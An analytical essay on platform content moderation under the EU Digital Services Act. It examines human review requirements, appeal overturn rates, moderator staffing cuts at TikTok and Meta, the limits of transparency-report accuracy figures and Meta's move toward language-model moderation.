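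A one-hour deadline is about 170 times as long as the 21 seconds London's TikTok moderators described, so it rushes decisions only when notices pile up. Suppose ten moderators who spend two minutes on each notice can clear 300 an hour, and 900 notices arrive at once. To meet a one-hour deadline, they would have 40 seconds for each. With 48 hours, they could still spend two minutes on each and clear the backlog in nine hours, even if 200 new notices arrived every hour. A platform with a short deadline therefore has to employ enough moderators for its busiest hour, hurry them, or remove posts without checking them.

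The penalties give platforms a financial reason to remove content even when they doubt the request. A platform that persistently misses the EU's one-hour limit risks a fine of up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, while obeying a mistaken order carries no comparable risk. The American law protects platforms that remove an image in good faith and gives the person who posted it no procedure for objecting.

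Fast removal is easy to defend for intimate images, since people can copy them within minutes and a later ruling cannot undo the exposure. The case for speed is weaker when a request is hard to judge. An image of a naked adult does not show whether the person consented, and a false request could lead a platform to remove lawful material. The platform could reduce that harm by hiding a disputed image at once and giving a human reviewer longer to decide whether to restore it.

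Courts take far longer over comparable questions. In 2019 the German politician Renate Künast went to court to get details of the users who had posted 22 abusive Facebook comments. Berlin's regional court first found that none of the comments was a criminal insult, then decided that six were. A higher court found in March 2020 that another six were. In December 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court overturned the rulings on the remaining ten because the lower courts had not properly weighed Künast's rights against freedom of expression.

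Most of those two years were spent waiting and exchanging arguments, so they don't show how long it takes to judge an insult. Courts also have more at stake, because their rulings bind people and influence later cases. But professional judges with full files reached four different results on the same comments. A moderator who has to apply a similar legal test in seconds will often face cases with no obvious answer.

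### Should a person review every complaint?

In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue against requiring human review of every complaint. They read Article 20(6) as allowing staff to supervise the complaint system without examining each case. They rely on the word "supervision" and on Recital 58, an explanatory passage that applies the phrase "subject to human review" to complaint-handling systems, not to complaints.

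The text of the article favours the opposite reading. It says that platforms may not take "the decisions" they send to complainants solely by automated means. A recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it. The word "supervision" leaves room for a junior employee or software to do much of the work, but a decision made without any human involvement would probably not satisfy the rest of the sentence.

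Griffin and Stallman argue more convincingly from the purpose of human involvement. They take six possible reasons for it from the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price: to correct errors, justify decisions, protect people's dignity, assign responsibility, help users deal with the system and preserve jobs. They consider correction, justification and help for users the most relevant to moderation. Overworked moderators who defer to software do little for any of these three, and a hurried review by a badly paid stranger does little to protect a user's dignity.

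Instead, they want a smaller, better-paid group of experts to study representative samples of decisions and correct the system's recurring faults. The experts would need to know what triggered a flag, and their feedback would have to reach the classifier. People who lose an entire account should generally still be able to appeal to a human they can communicate with.

Some invented figures show the appeal of this plan. If a platform removes ten million posts a month and 5 per cent of the removals are wrong, it wrongs 500,000 users. Experts who check a random 10,000 removals would find about 500 mistakes. If what they learn lowers the error rate to 4 per cent, 100,000 fewer users have posts wrongly removed the next month. If 2 per cent of the original 500,000 users complain, the platform receives 10,000 complaints. The careful moderator who catches 70 per cent of wrong flags would uphold 7,000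 of them, and the hurried one who catches 20 per cent would uphold 2,000.

Sampling does more good in this example, but almost none of it reaches the people who complained. Their claim to a hearing also doesn't depend only on how many errors it corrects. A complaint can give the platform information it never had. The person who wrote the holiday comment knows that the "threat" was a joke between friends, but an expert who samples the removal may not. Complaints also let users choose which decisions a person examines, whereas in a purely systemic scheme the platform chooses.

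The objection that human review costs too much depends on how many people complain. Griffin and Stallman cite 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments that YouTube removed in three months. If users contested 1 per cent of those removals and each complaint got two minutes, YouTube would need about 1,100 people, assuming that 60 per cent of them work on any given day, for six and a half productive hours each. At 10 per cent it would need about 11,000. A company of YouTube's size could afford 1,100 people, but 11,000 would be a serious burden. These estimates are based on worldwide removals, while Article 20 protects users in the EU.

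Their exception for account removals is probably too narrow. Mekić kept his account, yet a court found that hiding it from search affected him significantly. He could therefore claim human intervention under the GDPR, regardless of what the DSA requires. It would be better to base the exception on the effect on the user, so that a person also reviewed cases such as a hidden professional account or a news outlet's deleted report.

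For other posts, a platform could let software grant complaints but require a person to review a complaint before it is refused. This would reserve moderators' time for users whose complaints are about to be refused, but someone would have to watch for people who learn to trick the software into restoring harmful posts. Article 20(6) does not distinguish between granting and refusing a complaint, so on its stricter reading a person would have to take part in both. The article does not prevent a platform from adding expert audits, and the experts could use the complaints to decide what to examine.

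### The nearest human

Putting a person into an automated process also changes who gets the blame when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account of accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, the human operator is blamed despite having limited control over the system, and the system's reputation is protected.

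Moderators fit the description in part. Like others who work in what Wagner calls quasi-automated systems, they have formal responsibility but little control. A moderator who confirms a classifier's wrongful removal can lose accuracy points, a bonus or eventually the job. The accuracy score doesn't measure the work of the people who set the classifier's threshold and the time target or wrote the rule. A platform can then describe the removal as one reviewer's mistake, even if most reviewers would have made it under the same conditions.

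The comparison is weaker for legal liability. The DSA imposes its duties and fines on platforms, not on individual moderators, and the Amsterdam courts held Uber and X responsible for their own systems. The public rarely learns a moderator's name, whereas investigators examined the Air France pilots' actions minute by minute. Moderators bear blame mainly as employees.

If courts follow the Uber ruling, data-protection law will require a company that points to a human reviewer to show what that reviewer could do. A regulator could go further and ask for the handling time, the information on the reviewer's screen and the classifier's output whenever a platform attributes a wrongful removal to human error.

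## Whether appeals correct mistakes

An appeal gives a platform a second chance to catch a mistake. On the stricter reading of Article 20(6) of the DSA, a person has to take part in deciding the appeal. How much the user's knowledge of their own post helps depends on what they can submit and on which person or system reads it.

### What the user can say

In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that neither Facebook nor Instagram appeared to let users add explanations or supporting evidence to an appeal, according to the news site EUbusiness. If so, a user whose "I'm going to kill you for this" comment was removed could not explain that it was written to a friend. Meta disputed the finding, and *TikTok, Meta question EU findings of DSA breaches over researchers, user appeals* (Tar, 2025) reports that the company said it had already made changes.

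Without an explanation from the user, a second moderator can catch a slip, such as a wrong click or an unread caption, but can't learn any context the first moderator lacked. At Meta, the second moderator may not have the first one's reasons either.

Meta has since agreed to change the process. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* says that the Commission made the company's commitments legally binding on 30 November 2026 and gave it four months to carry them out. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that users in the EU will get a text box for their explanation and can attach up to three files. The Commission closed this part of its investigation without a fine, but other parts continue.

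The person who wrote the holiday comment could then attach a screenshot of the friend's laughing reply. But a 100-word explanation takes about 25 seconds to read, longer than many moderators say they get for a whole decision. If Meta adds the box without allowing more time for appeals, moderators will have to skim the explanation or ignore it. Software could read it almost instantly and might use it well, though users would also learn which excuses work. The Commission's announcement doesn't say whether moderators or software will read the explanations.

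### Who or what looks again

Some appeals get no review. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes a case in which a user reported an explicit AI-generated image of an Indian public figure on Instagram. Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without review. The user appealed, and the system automatically closed the appeal too. Meta removed the image and disabled the account that had posted it only after the Oversight Board selected the case.

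It is hard to find out what share of appeals a person handles. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems and that platforms reversed 30 per cent of them. It doesn't give the share that a person handled, and neither do the complaint figures that the DSA requires platforms to publish. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban is often through more AI, but doesn't give the share either.

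There were few enough appeals for people to have decided them all. The 165 million appeals over two years average about 226,000 a day. At two minutes each, the platforms together would need about 1,900 moderators, assuming the same shifts as in the YouTube estimate. At 20 seconds each, they would need about 320. Sudden surges and the EU's many languages would raise both numbers, but human review of every internal appeal looks affordable for companies of this size.

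### Why 30 per cent is not the error rate

People who appeal are not a random sample of those affected by moderation decisions, so the Commission's figure does not show that platforms get 30 per cent of their decisions wrong. Someone whose harmless joke is removed has more reason to appeal than a seller of counterfeit watches who expected to lose the listing.

Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 5 per cent of the removals are wrong. Users appeal 20 per cent of the 50,000 wrong removals and 2 per cent of the 950,000 right ones, so there are 10,000 justified appeals and 19,000 unjustified ones. A perfect appeal process would grant only the justified appeals, overturning about 34 per cent of appealed decisions, which is almost seven times the error rate among all removals.

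More generally, let *e* be the share of removals that are wrong, *w* the share of wrong removals that users appeal, and *v* the share of right removals that they appeal. If the appeal process makes no mistakes, the overturn rate *R* satisfies

*R* / (1 − *R*) = [*e* / (1 − *e*)] × (*w* / *v*)

The same overturn rate can therefore come from very different error rates, depending on how much more likely users are to appeal a wrong removal than a correct one. The table shows the error rates that a 30 per cent overturn rate would imply.

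| Likelihood of appealing a wrong removal, compared with a right one | Share of all removals that are wrong |
|---|---|
| The same | 30% |
| Twice as high | 18% |
| 5 times as high | 8% |
| 10 times as high | 4% |
| 50 times as high | Under 1% |

An overturn rate also doesn't show how well the appeal process works. In the example with a million removals, the careful moderator from the earlier thought experiment, who clears 70 per cent of wrong removals and 5 per cent of right ones, would overturn 27 per cent of the appealed decisions. The hurried one, who clears only 20 per cent of wrong removals, would overturn 10 per cent. A perfect process would overturn 34 per cent, but so would a program that granted 34 per cent of appeals at random. That program would restore about 3,400 posts that follow the rules and 6,600 that break them. Specialists who checked a random sample of granted and refused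 appeals, without knowing the outcomes, would soon notice the difference between the two processes.

Even the perfect process leaves 40,000 innocent posts offline because the users who posted them never appealed. Making it easier to appeal can therefore matter as much as deciding appeals better. With the careful moderator deciding appeals, the platform restores 7,000 more innocent posts if the share of wrongly treated users who appeal rises from 20 to 40 per cent. Replacing the hurried moderator with the careful one, with no change in who appeals, restores 5,000 more.

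### Appeals Centre Europe

Under Article 21 of the DSA, users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. One is Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Users pay nothing. The Centre asks the platform for the content and judges whether the decision followed the platform's own policies, taking human rights into account. Platforms must engage in good faith, but they don't have to follow the Centre's decisions.

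Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* records more than 24,000 disputes, about 12,400 of them eligible. The Centre made over 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days on average. Its staff reviewed the content in 2,907 of these and disagreed with the platform in 1,714, or 59 per cent. The other 7,378 were default decisions, which the Centre may make in the user's favour when a platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days.

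| What the user disputed | Decisions after a review of the content | Overturned after review | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A removed post | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| A post left up | Over 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| A suspended account | Under 150 | 35% | About 5,000, by subtraction |

The Centre makes default decisions without judging whether the platform was right, so they are better evidence of how platforms cooperate than of how they moderate. Counting all defaults as overturned decisions would raise the overturn rate from 59 to 88 per cent, mostly because platforms so rarely supply the content in account cases.

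Excluding the default decisions doesn't make the remaining cases representative, because platforms influence which disputes the Centre can review. They might withhold content in cases they expect to lose, or be unable to find it. Some platforms tell the Centre they can't locate the content, while others send only the text of the user's profile. For posts left up, the Centre can follow the user's link, which helps explain why it reviewed so many more of those.

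The 59 per cent also depends heavily on who brings disputes. Of the 2,907 cases reviewed, 1,433 concerned posts that users had reported as hate speech and platforms had left up. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 70 per cent of these. Three campaign groups from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium submitted more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about posts left up. The groups were looking for serious failures, so their cases can reveal gaps in enforcement but not how common those gaps are.

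A high overturn rate for posts left up is also weak evidence that human moderators made mistakes. The Centre says that most of the Slovak group's disputes involved hate speech that automated filters had missed or that platforms had not assessed at all. Human moderators may therefore not have reviewed many of these posts before the dispute.

The results by policy are more informative than a single overturn rate, because they suggest that platforms make different kinds of mistakes under different rules. For restricted goods, which are products whose sale platforms limit or ban, the Centre overturned 65 of 100 removals but none of the 19 decisions to leave a post up. For hate speech, it overturned 45 per cent of removals and 70 per cent of decisions to leave posts up. If these cases are at all typical, platforms are too strict about restricted goods and too lenient about hate speech.

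The Centre started with a grant from the Meta-funded trust that finances the Oversight Board, and it charges platforms a fee for each case. The grant could raise suspicions that the Centre favours Meta, though it criticises the company sharply and disagreed with 71 per cent of the decisions it reviewed in which Instagram had left a post up. The fees give the Centre an incentive to side with users, because a reputation for doing so attracts more disputes. Neither the grant nor the fees show that its decisions are biased, but outside researchers could test for bias by checking a sample.

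Users can go to a body like the Centre without first appealing to the platform. The Centre's figures don't separate those users from people who had already lost an internal appeal, so the 59 per cent doesn't measure the share of internal appeals that platforms wrongly refused. For the same reason, comparing it with the Commission's 30 per cent doesn't show that the Centre is better at finding mistakes.

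Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives an overturn rate of 74 per cent after review for October 2025 to September 2026. This period overlaps with the earlier report's by six months. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that platforms got worse, because the mix of disputes changed. Fraud and scams became the largest area of eligible disputes from April 2026, and in the earlier report the Centre had overturned 36 of 45 decisions to leave suspected scams up.

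Platforms often don't reverse their decisions after a user wins a dispute. A Czech photographer did succeed, after complaining in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude even though the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules required. The Centre sided with the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. But of the more than 1,000 decisions on the three campaign groups' cases, the Centre knows of only a handful that platforms carried out.

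### One cartoon and 215 appeals

Even when people decide appeals quickly and correctly, the platform may keep making the same mistake. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that reworked the national police crest to show three officers kicking and beating a person on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later because it matched an image in a Media Matching Service bank, one of the company's databases of image fingerprints. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a human reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations.

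Software then removed the same image wherever it found it. Users appealed 215 of these removals, and 210 of the appeals (98 per cent) succeeded. Each successful appeal restored one post, but the cartoon stayed in the bank and could trigger more removals.

The user whose case reached the Board lost their appeal, apparently as one of the five whose appeals failed. Meta upheld the removal but changed the reason from its rule on dangerous organisations to its rule on violence and incitement. It later admitted that both decisions were wrong. The change of reason suggests that Meta did more than automatically approve the first decision, although the appeal still didn't correct the mistake.

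Meta said two reviewers had to agree before an image was added to this type of bank, as a safeguard against mistaken entries. The appeal results suggest that each reviewer had a 5 in 215 chance of misjudging the cartoon. If so, two independent reviewers would both misjudge it about once in 1,850 attempts. A few such mistakes are likely if thousands of harmless images come up for review, and they would be more common if reviewers misread a rule in the same way.

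Meta also had an alarm for banked images with many successful appeals. It alerted an engineering team around the time of the removal, but Meta had still not taken the cartoon out of the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta reversed the remaining removals and the resulting penalties only after the Board selected the case.

The moderators who decided the 210 successful appeals did well on two of the four tests for nominal review, since they disagreed with the automated removals and had the authority to restore posts. But their decisions didn't automatically correct the bank entry that had caused the removals. Although the appeals contained ample evidence that the entry was faulty, nobody who could fix it acted on it.

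The 215 appeals count only the removals that users contested. Meta told the Board the total number of posts removed but did not allow the Board to publish it. If one in 20 affected users appealed, the bank removed about 4,300 copies. The comment in the Board's case had only three views when Meta removed it, so a system that prioritized posts for review by audience size would probably not have selected it.

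The Board wanted a high rate of successful appeals to trigger a review of the bank entry. Meta agreed to do this in part in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023. It expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which stops enforcement against a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals, provided a large enough share of appeals succeed. A breaker set at ten successful appeals, for example, would have stopped the cartoon's removal long before the 210th successful appeal.

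The Board asked Meta to publish the rate at which harmless content gets into its banks. Meta refused, arguing that figures for one component would give an incomplete picture of a larger system. That argument is less convincing against this rate, which Meta could estimate by auditing a random sample of entries and publish with an explanation of its limits. It would be a fair objection to publishing overturn rates alone, which have the same selection problem as the Commission's 30 per cent.

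### Disabled accounts

A user who loses an account can lose a business, contact with friends and years of photographs, and may also lose access to the appeal form. MyJoyOnline's *Meta repeatedly snubs EU body over Facebook and Instagram user bans* reports that more than 500 people contacted the BBC in 2025 about bans on the two platforms, saying they had been unable to appeal or speak to anyone at Meta. Meta frequently reversed bans when the BBC raised individual cases. It may have reversed some to avoid bad publicity, and the BBC may have picked the strongest cases. But the reversals suggest that ordinary appeals had missed, or never reached, mistakes that Meta could recognise when it reviewed them.

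Appeals Centre Europe has been able to review few such bans. It received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta sent it the content in fewer than 100, about 2 per cent. The Centre's 35 per cent overturn rate for account cases on all platforms is therefore weak evidence about the thousands of bans it couldn't review.

In June 2026 the Oversight Board published its first decision on a disabled account. It agreed with Meta that the account, which had targeted public figures, should stay disabled, but it also used the case to examine how Meta handles account bans in general. MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that the Board called for a fair appeals process. According to the news site Infobae, the Board also recommended clearer explanations and human review of difficult cases.

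The Board had received more than 750 public comments. Many users wrote that they couldn't appeal or never got an explanation, and many said decisions seemed automatic even on appeal, according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*. People with bad experiences are the most likely to comment, and users can't tell from a standard reply whether a person wrote it, approved it or never saw it. The comments are therefore good evidence that the process is opaque but weaker evidence that no people are involved. Meta says in its 2026 plan that people make the final decision on these appeals.

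Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 657 incidents in 44 countries between January and June 2026, 514 of them on Meta's platforms. These figures come from Infobae, which relied on other outlets' accounts of the group's report. Users said they had appealed in 296 cases. The group had a documented response in 98 of those (33 per cent), but it doesn't know whether a person wrote any of the responses.

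Some of the other 198 users may have received a reply that Repro Uncensored never saw. The group counts only the cases it could document, and it doesn't claim that every restriction was a mistake. Its figure is a reason to ask how often platforms answer appeals, but it can't be used as an estimate for all users. Platforms know when each appeal arrived, when they replied and whether a moderator opened the case, so they could publish the actual response rate without revealing anything about individual users.

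## What happened when human moderators were withdrawn

If human moderators check automated decisions in name only, a platform that withdraws its moderators should make about as many mistakes as before. Several platforms have withdrawn moderators, some for a few months and some permanently. None did so as an experiment, and they changed other things at the same time, so the results are only a rough test of what the moderators contributed.

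### Spring 2020

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, YouTube and Facebook sent most of their moderators home, where privacy and safety rules prevented them from doing much of the work. YouTube announced that software would remove more videos without human review and warned that this would lead to more mistakes. Readers can compare the first two quarters of the year using the company's transparency reports.

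| YouTube, 2020 | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Users appealed nearly the same share of removals in both quarters (2.7 and 2.9 per cent), but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second. If users' appeal habits and the accuracy of appeal decisions stayed the same, the odds that a removal was wrong roughly tripled. For example, if users were five times as likely to appeal a wrong removal as a right one, wrong removals rose from about 6 per cent of the total (380,000 videos) to 16 per cent (1.9 million). On the same assumptions, YouTube also removed 3.8 million more videos that broke its rules than in the first quarter.

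Several things besides the moderators' absence affected the figures. YouTube said it had to choose between removing too little and removing too much, and that it chose to remove too much on the most sensitive subjects. Removals of videos that software linked to violent extremism or harm to children more than tripled, which partly reflects this decision to act on weaker evidence. People stuck at home may also have uploaded more. YouTube assigned extra staff to appeals, who may have caught mistakes that the usual team would have missed. It also mostly withheld strikes, the penalties that can lead to a creator losing their channel, for videos that software had removed without review, so creators had less reason to appeal.

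In September 2020 YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more human moderators because machines could not be as precise. Removals fell to 7.9 million in the third quarter, then rose to 9.3 million in the fourth, so total removals are a poor measure of how many moderators were working.

Facebook had the opposite problem on Instagram, which acted on 1.3 million posts about suicide and self-injury in the first quarter of 2020 but only about 275,000 in the second. Facebook said it relied heavily on people to review this material, and that their decisions also helped its software find copies. In the third quarter, with some moderators back, the number returned to 1.3 million, so the moderators' absence probably caused most of the drop. Between the first and second quarters, Facebook's removals of hate speech more than doubled, from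 9.6 million to 22.5 million, which the company attributed largely to wider use of automation.

Facebook's appeal figures are little help in judging these removals, because Facebook could not always offer users an appeal that spring. YouTube's mistakes became known largely because people still reviewed appeals. If software had decided those appeals the same way it decided the removals, fewer would have succeeded, and YouTube would have appeared more accurate.

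### Fewer moderators in Europe

The recent reductions have been slower and look permanent. TikTok had 6,354 people moderating its EU content in the first half of 2024 (Kroet, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*) and 5,807 by December 2024 (Mobile Marketing Reads, *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*). In the first half of 2026 it had 3,738, which was 64 more than in the previous six months, according to the trade site Social Media Today.

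| Platform | Period or report | EU moderators |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | October to December 2023 | 6,287 |
| TikTok | January to June 2024 | 6,354 |
| TikTok | December 2024 | 5,807 |
| TikTok | July to December 2025 | 3,674 |
| TikTok | January to June 2026 | 3,738 |
| Meta | Figure reported in March 2026 | About 7,700 |
| Meta | Report for January to June 2026 | About 5,900 |

TikTok's EU workforce shrank by 42 per cent between the first half of 2024 and the second half of 2025, and Meta's shrank by 23 per cent between its two reports. In the summer of 2025, TikTok cut moderator jobs in London, and its moderators in Berlin went on strike over a plan to replace about 150 of them with software and outside contractors, according to the trade union ver.di.

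A platform can also lose language expertise while its total headcount rises. In early 2024 TikTok's total number of moderators grew by 67, but the number who work in no particular language, checking content such as profiles and photographs, rose from 413 to 1,508. The number assigned to languages fell by about 1,000, including 836 for English and 240 for German. Kroet also found six moderators for Estonian and none for Maltese or Irish. If 60 per cent of the six work on a given day, spread over 24 hours, TikTok has about one Estonian-language moderator on duty at a time.

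These cuts do not break any staffing rule. Virkkunen (2025), an executive vice-president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament after changes at TikTok that the DSA has no specific rules on moderation resources. Platforms must still enforce their own rules diligently, objectively and proportionately.

Removal figures are a poor measure of how much work people still do. TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 per cent of them automatically, according to Social Media Today. That leaves about 6.1 million removals involving people, or 34,000 a day. If 60 per cent of the 3,738 moderators were at work each day, each would have made about 15 removals a day. TikTok's London moderators described a target of 1,000 videos a day. Even if EU moderators work at a fraction of that pace, they must spend most of their time on posts they leave up or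 on decisions that don't count as removals.

A platform could therefore dismiss many of the people who clear innocent posts without much changing the share of its removals that are automated. The effect would be wrongful removals that nobody reversed, or harmful posts that stayed up.

### What TikTok's 97.6 per cent measures

For the second half of 2025, TikTok reported that automated systems acted on 93.8 per cent of violating content without human review. Social Media Today quotes it as saying that 97.6 per cent of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". The 93.8 per cent cannot be compared with figures from earlier years, because TikTok counted comments in its removals for the first time. Comments are short and numerous, so software probably handles a larger share of them than of other content. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* gives a total of about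 112 million removals, compared with almost 24.5 million in an earlier report.

The 97.6 per cent figure is precision, though news coverage often calls it accuracy. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the figures that eight platforms filed for the same six months under the EU's new template. In the template, accuracy is the share of all the software's decisions that are right, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software catches.

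| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook reported perfect accuracy even though its software missed almost half of the rule-breaking posts. Both figures can be true because nearly all posts follow the rules, and leaving each one alone counts as a correct decision.

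The posts in TikTok's test must have been very different. Let *v* be the share of tested posts that break the rules, *p* the precision and *r* the recall. The share of wrong decisions is then

1 − accuracy = *v* × [(1 − *r*) + *r* × (1 − *p*) / *p*]

TikTok's figures give a *v* of about 96 per cent. Yet TikTok removes only about 0.5 per cent of videos uploaded worldwide, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. If TikTok's three figures come from a single sample, almost all the posts in it broke the rules, perhaps because TikTok drew the sample from posts already under suspicion. The 93.8 per cent recall may therefore leave out harmful videos that nobody suspected.

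Snapchat reported precision of 94 per cent, recall of 95 per cent and accuracy of 84 per cent. These figures can't all describe the same sample, because accuracy would have to be at least about 90 per cent with that precision and recall. Snapchat may have averaged figures from different countries. Whatever the reason, the table can't be used to rank the platforms.

TikTok's method for confirming that decisions were correct matters as much as the definition. In its first EU report, TikTok (2023) judged its automated removals by the outcomes of users' appeals, and the second report extended the measure to more kinds of automated action. TikTok later claimed 99.1 per cent accuracy for each half of 2024. A measure based on appeals can count a wrongful removal as correct because nobody contested it. In the earlier example, 50,000 of a million removals were wrong, but even a perfect appeal process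 would reverse only 10,000 because users did not appeal the rest. The platform could then report 99 per cent accuracy when the true figure was 95 per cent.

TikTok may since have switched to a better method, such as checking a random sample, which could explain the drop in reported accuracy from 99.1 to 97.6 per cent without its software having got worse. If 97.6 per cent is right, the software still made about 2.5 million wrongful removals in the EU in six months. Worldwide, TikTok reinstated 8.4 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, or 4.8 per cent of the 175 million it removed. That is twice the error rate TikTok reported for its software in the EU, but the two figures don't contradict each other, because some of the reinstated videos may have been removed by human moderators or in an earlier quarter.

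### Do the reports match the EU's database?

Platforms must also send the European Commission a statement of reasons for each moderation decision, which goes into a public database. In principle, researchers could use the database to see how the human share of decisions changed after each round of layoffs. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million statements from late 2023 and early 2024. They found that platforms had made the vast majority of decisions automatically and automated decisions came faster. But the database didn't record the language of a post, so it can't show whether the loss of German or Estonian moderators affected posts in those languages.

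Trujillo and colleagues compared 630 million newer statements with the platforms' reports and found that the two often differed. TikTok reported 258.7 million actions taken on its own initiative under its rules, but the database contained 169.2 million. TikTok also sent no statements on 36 days, and the median statement arrived almost 18 days after the decision. TikTok's share of automated actions was roughly the same in the database and the report.

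Facebook's and Instagram's totals matched better, but neither platform marked any of its statements as fully automated, though both reported extensive automated moderation. The database therefore can't be used to track the change most relevant to Meta's moderators. X marked nearly all its statements as free of automation, which the researchers consider implausible because it had usually acted on the day the post appeared.

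Some discrepancies may have innocent explanations. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, found that Instagram's first report gave a total of 76.3 million removals, 71.4 million more than the sum of the listed categories. The total included "other violations", and the table had no row for spam. The next report had one, and spam made up 29.6 million of its 37 million removals. Spam therefore probably explains much of the gap, though readers could not have known that from the first report.

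Because of these mismatches, nobody outside the platforms can yet use the reports and database to measure how the moderators' departure affected European users. None of this shows that platforms falsified their figures.

### Meta's plan for 2026

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on outside vendors and more on systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta reserves some jobs for people, who will write the policies, train and test the models, make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, and decide when to inform the police. It promises to switch to "AI-first enforcement" only where a model has consistently outperformed its existing systems in all tests, and to strengthen its own team of specialists.

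By June, Meta had handed language models about half of the requests that once went to human moderators, according to a Financial Times report. Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* says Meta planned to raise the share to more than 90 per cent for some types of content by the end of the year. Summaries of the report differ on the year Meta reached half. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* gives 2025, while Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом* gives 2026. Some later coverage, including the Irish Examiner's *AI bots trained to replace humans won't keep children safe online*, applied the 90 per cent figure to all of Meta's moderation, but the Financial Times did not report that.

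In the second step, the models' share rises from 50 to 90 of every 100 requests, and the number left for people falls from 50 to ten, a further cut of 80 per cent in human reviews.

The remaining moderators could in theory have more time for each decision if they received fewer requests. If half of the EU requests had moved to models between Meta's two headcounts, and the total had stayed the same, the later 5,900 moderators would have had about 50 per cent more time for each decision than the earlier 7,700. But the shift probably didn't happen exactly between those two dates, and the remaining posts are likely to be harder to judge.

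On 25 November 2026 the Guardian published a different account from several anonymous Meta workers, which Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) summarises. They said that Meta had cut some moderation teams to a half or a third of their former size, and one called the result "skeleton teams". They said the software misread context, especially outside English, and often deleted posts that should have stayed up. It had also become much harder, they said, to get someone to reverse a decision, even for people who knew an employee.

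Employees can see internal failures that outsiders can't, but they also have reason to oppose cuts that threaten their jobs. Their account agrees with that of an insider in the Financial Times report, who said the models still removed or hid harmless posts and had too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Staff also complained that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, which Meta denies.

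Repro Uncensored counted 210 incidents on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 514 in the first half of 2026, almost a fivefold increase in the monthly rate. The increase is consistent with the employees' warnings, but better publicity for the group's work could also have raised the count. Infobae notes that the figures don't show that AI caused each restriction.

### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes

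Meta says its latest systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human moderators on average and detect 10 per cent more real violations. In May 2025 it had claimed only that language models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas", according to the public radio station WYSU (2025). The new figures come from Meta's own tests, which Ekonomichna Pravda describes as preliminary. Infobae found no description of how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included. No independent party has verified the figures.

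A relative figure doesn't show the error rate itself. If people make mistakes on 10 per cent of posts, an error rate 13 per cent lower is 8.7 per cent; if they make mistakes on 2 per cent, it is 1.74 per cent. Software can also act on more posts than people could, so even with an error rate 13 per cent lower, the total number of mistakes rises if the platform makes over 15 per cent more decisions.

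Moderation can also get worse for some users while the average improves. Of 1,000 mistakes by human moderators, 800 might be on posts in English and 200 on posts in other languages. A model that made 25 per cent fewer mistakes in English and 35 per cent more in other languages would make 600 and 270, for a total of 870, or 13 per cent fewer. Meta's claim and its employees' complaint about other languages could therefore both be true.

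Results must also vary by rule. Meta says that in early tests on adult sexual solicitation, its AI caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and made over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. If those results held up and counted towards the average, the improvement on other rules must have been below 13 per cent, and the models may have done worse than people on some of them.

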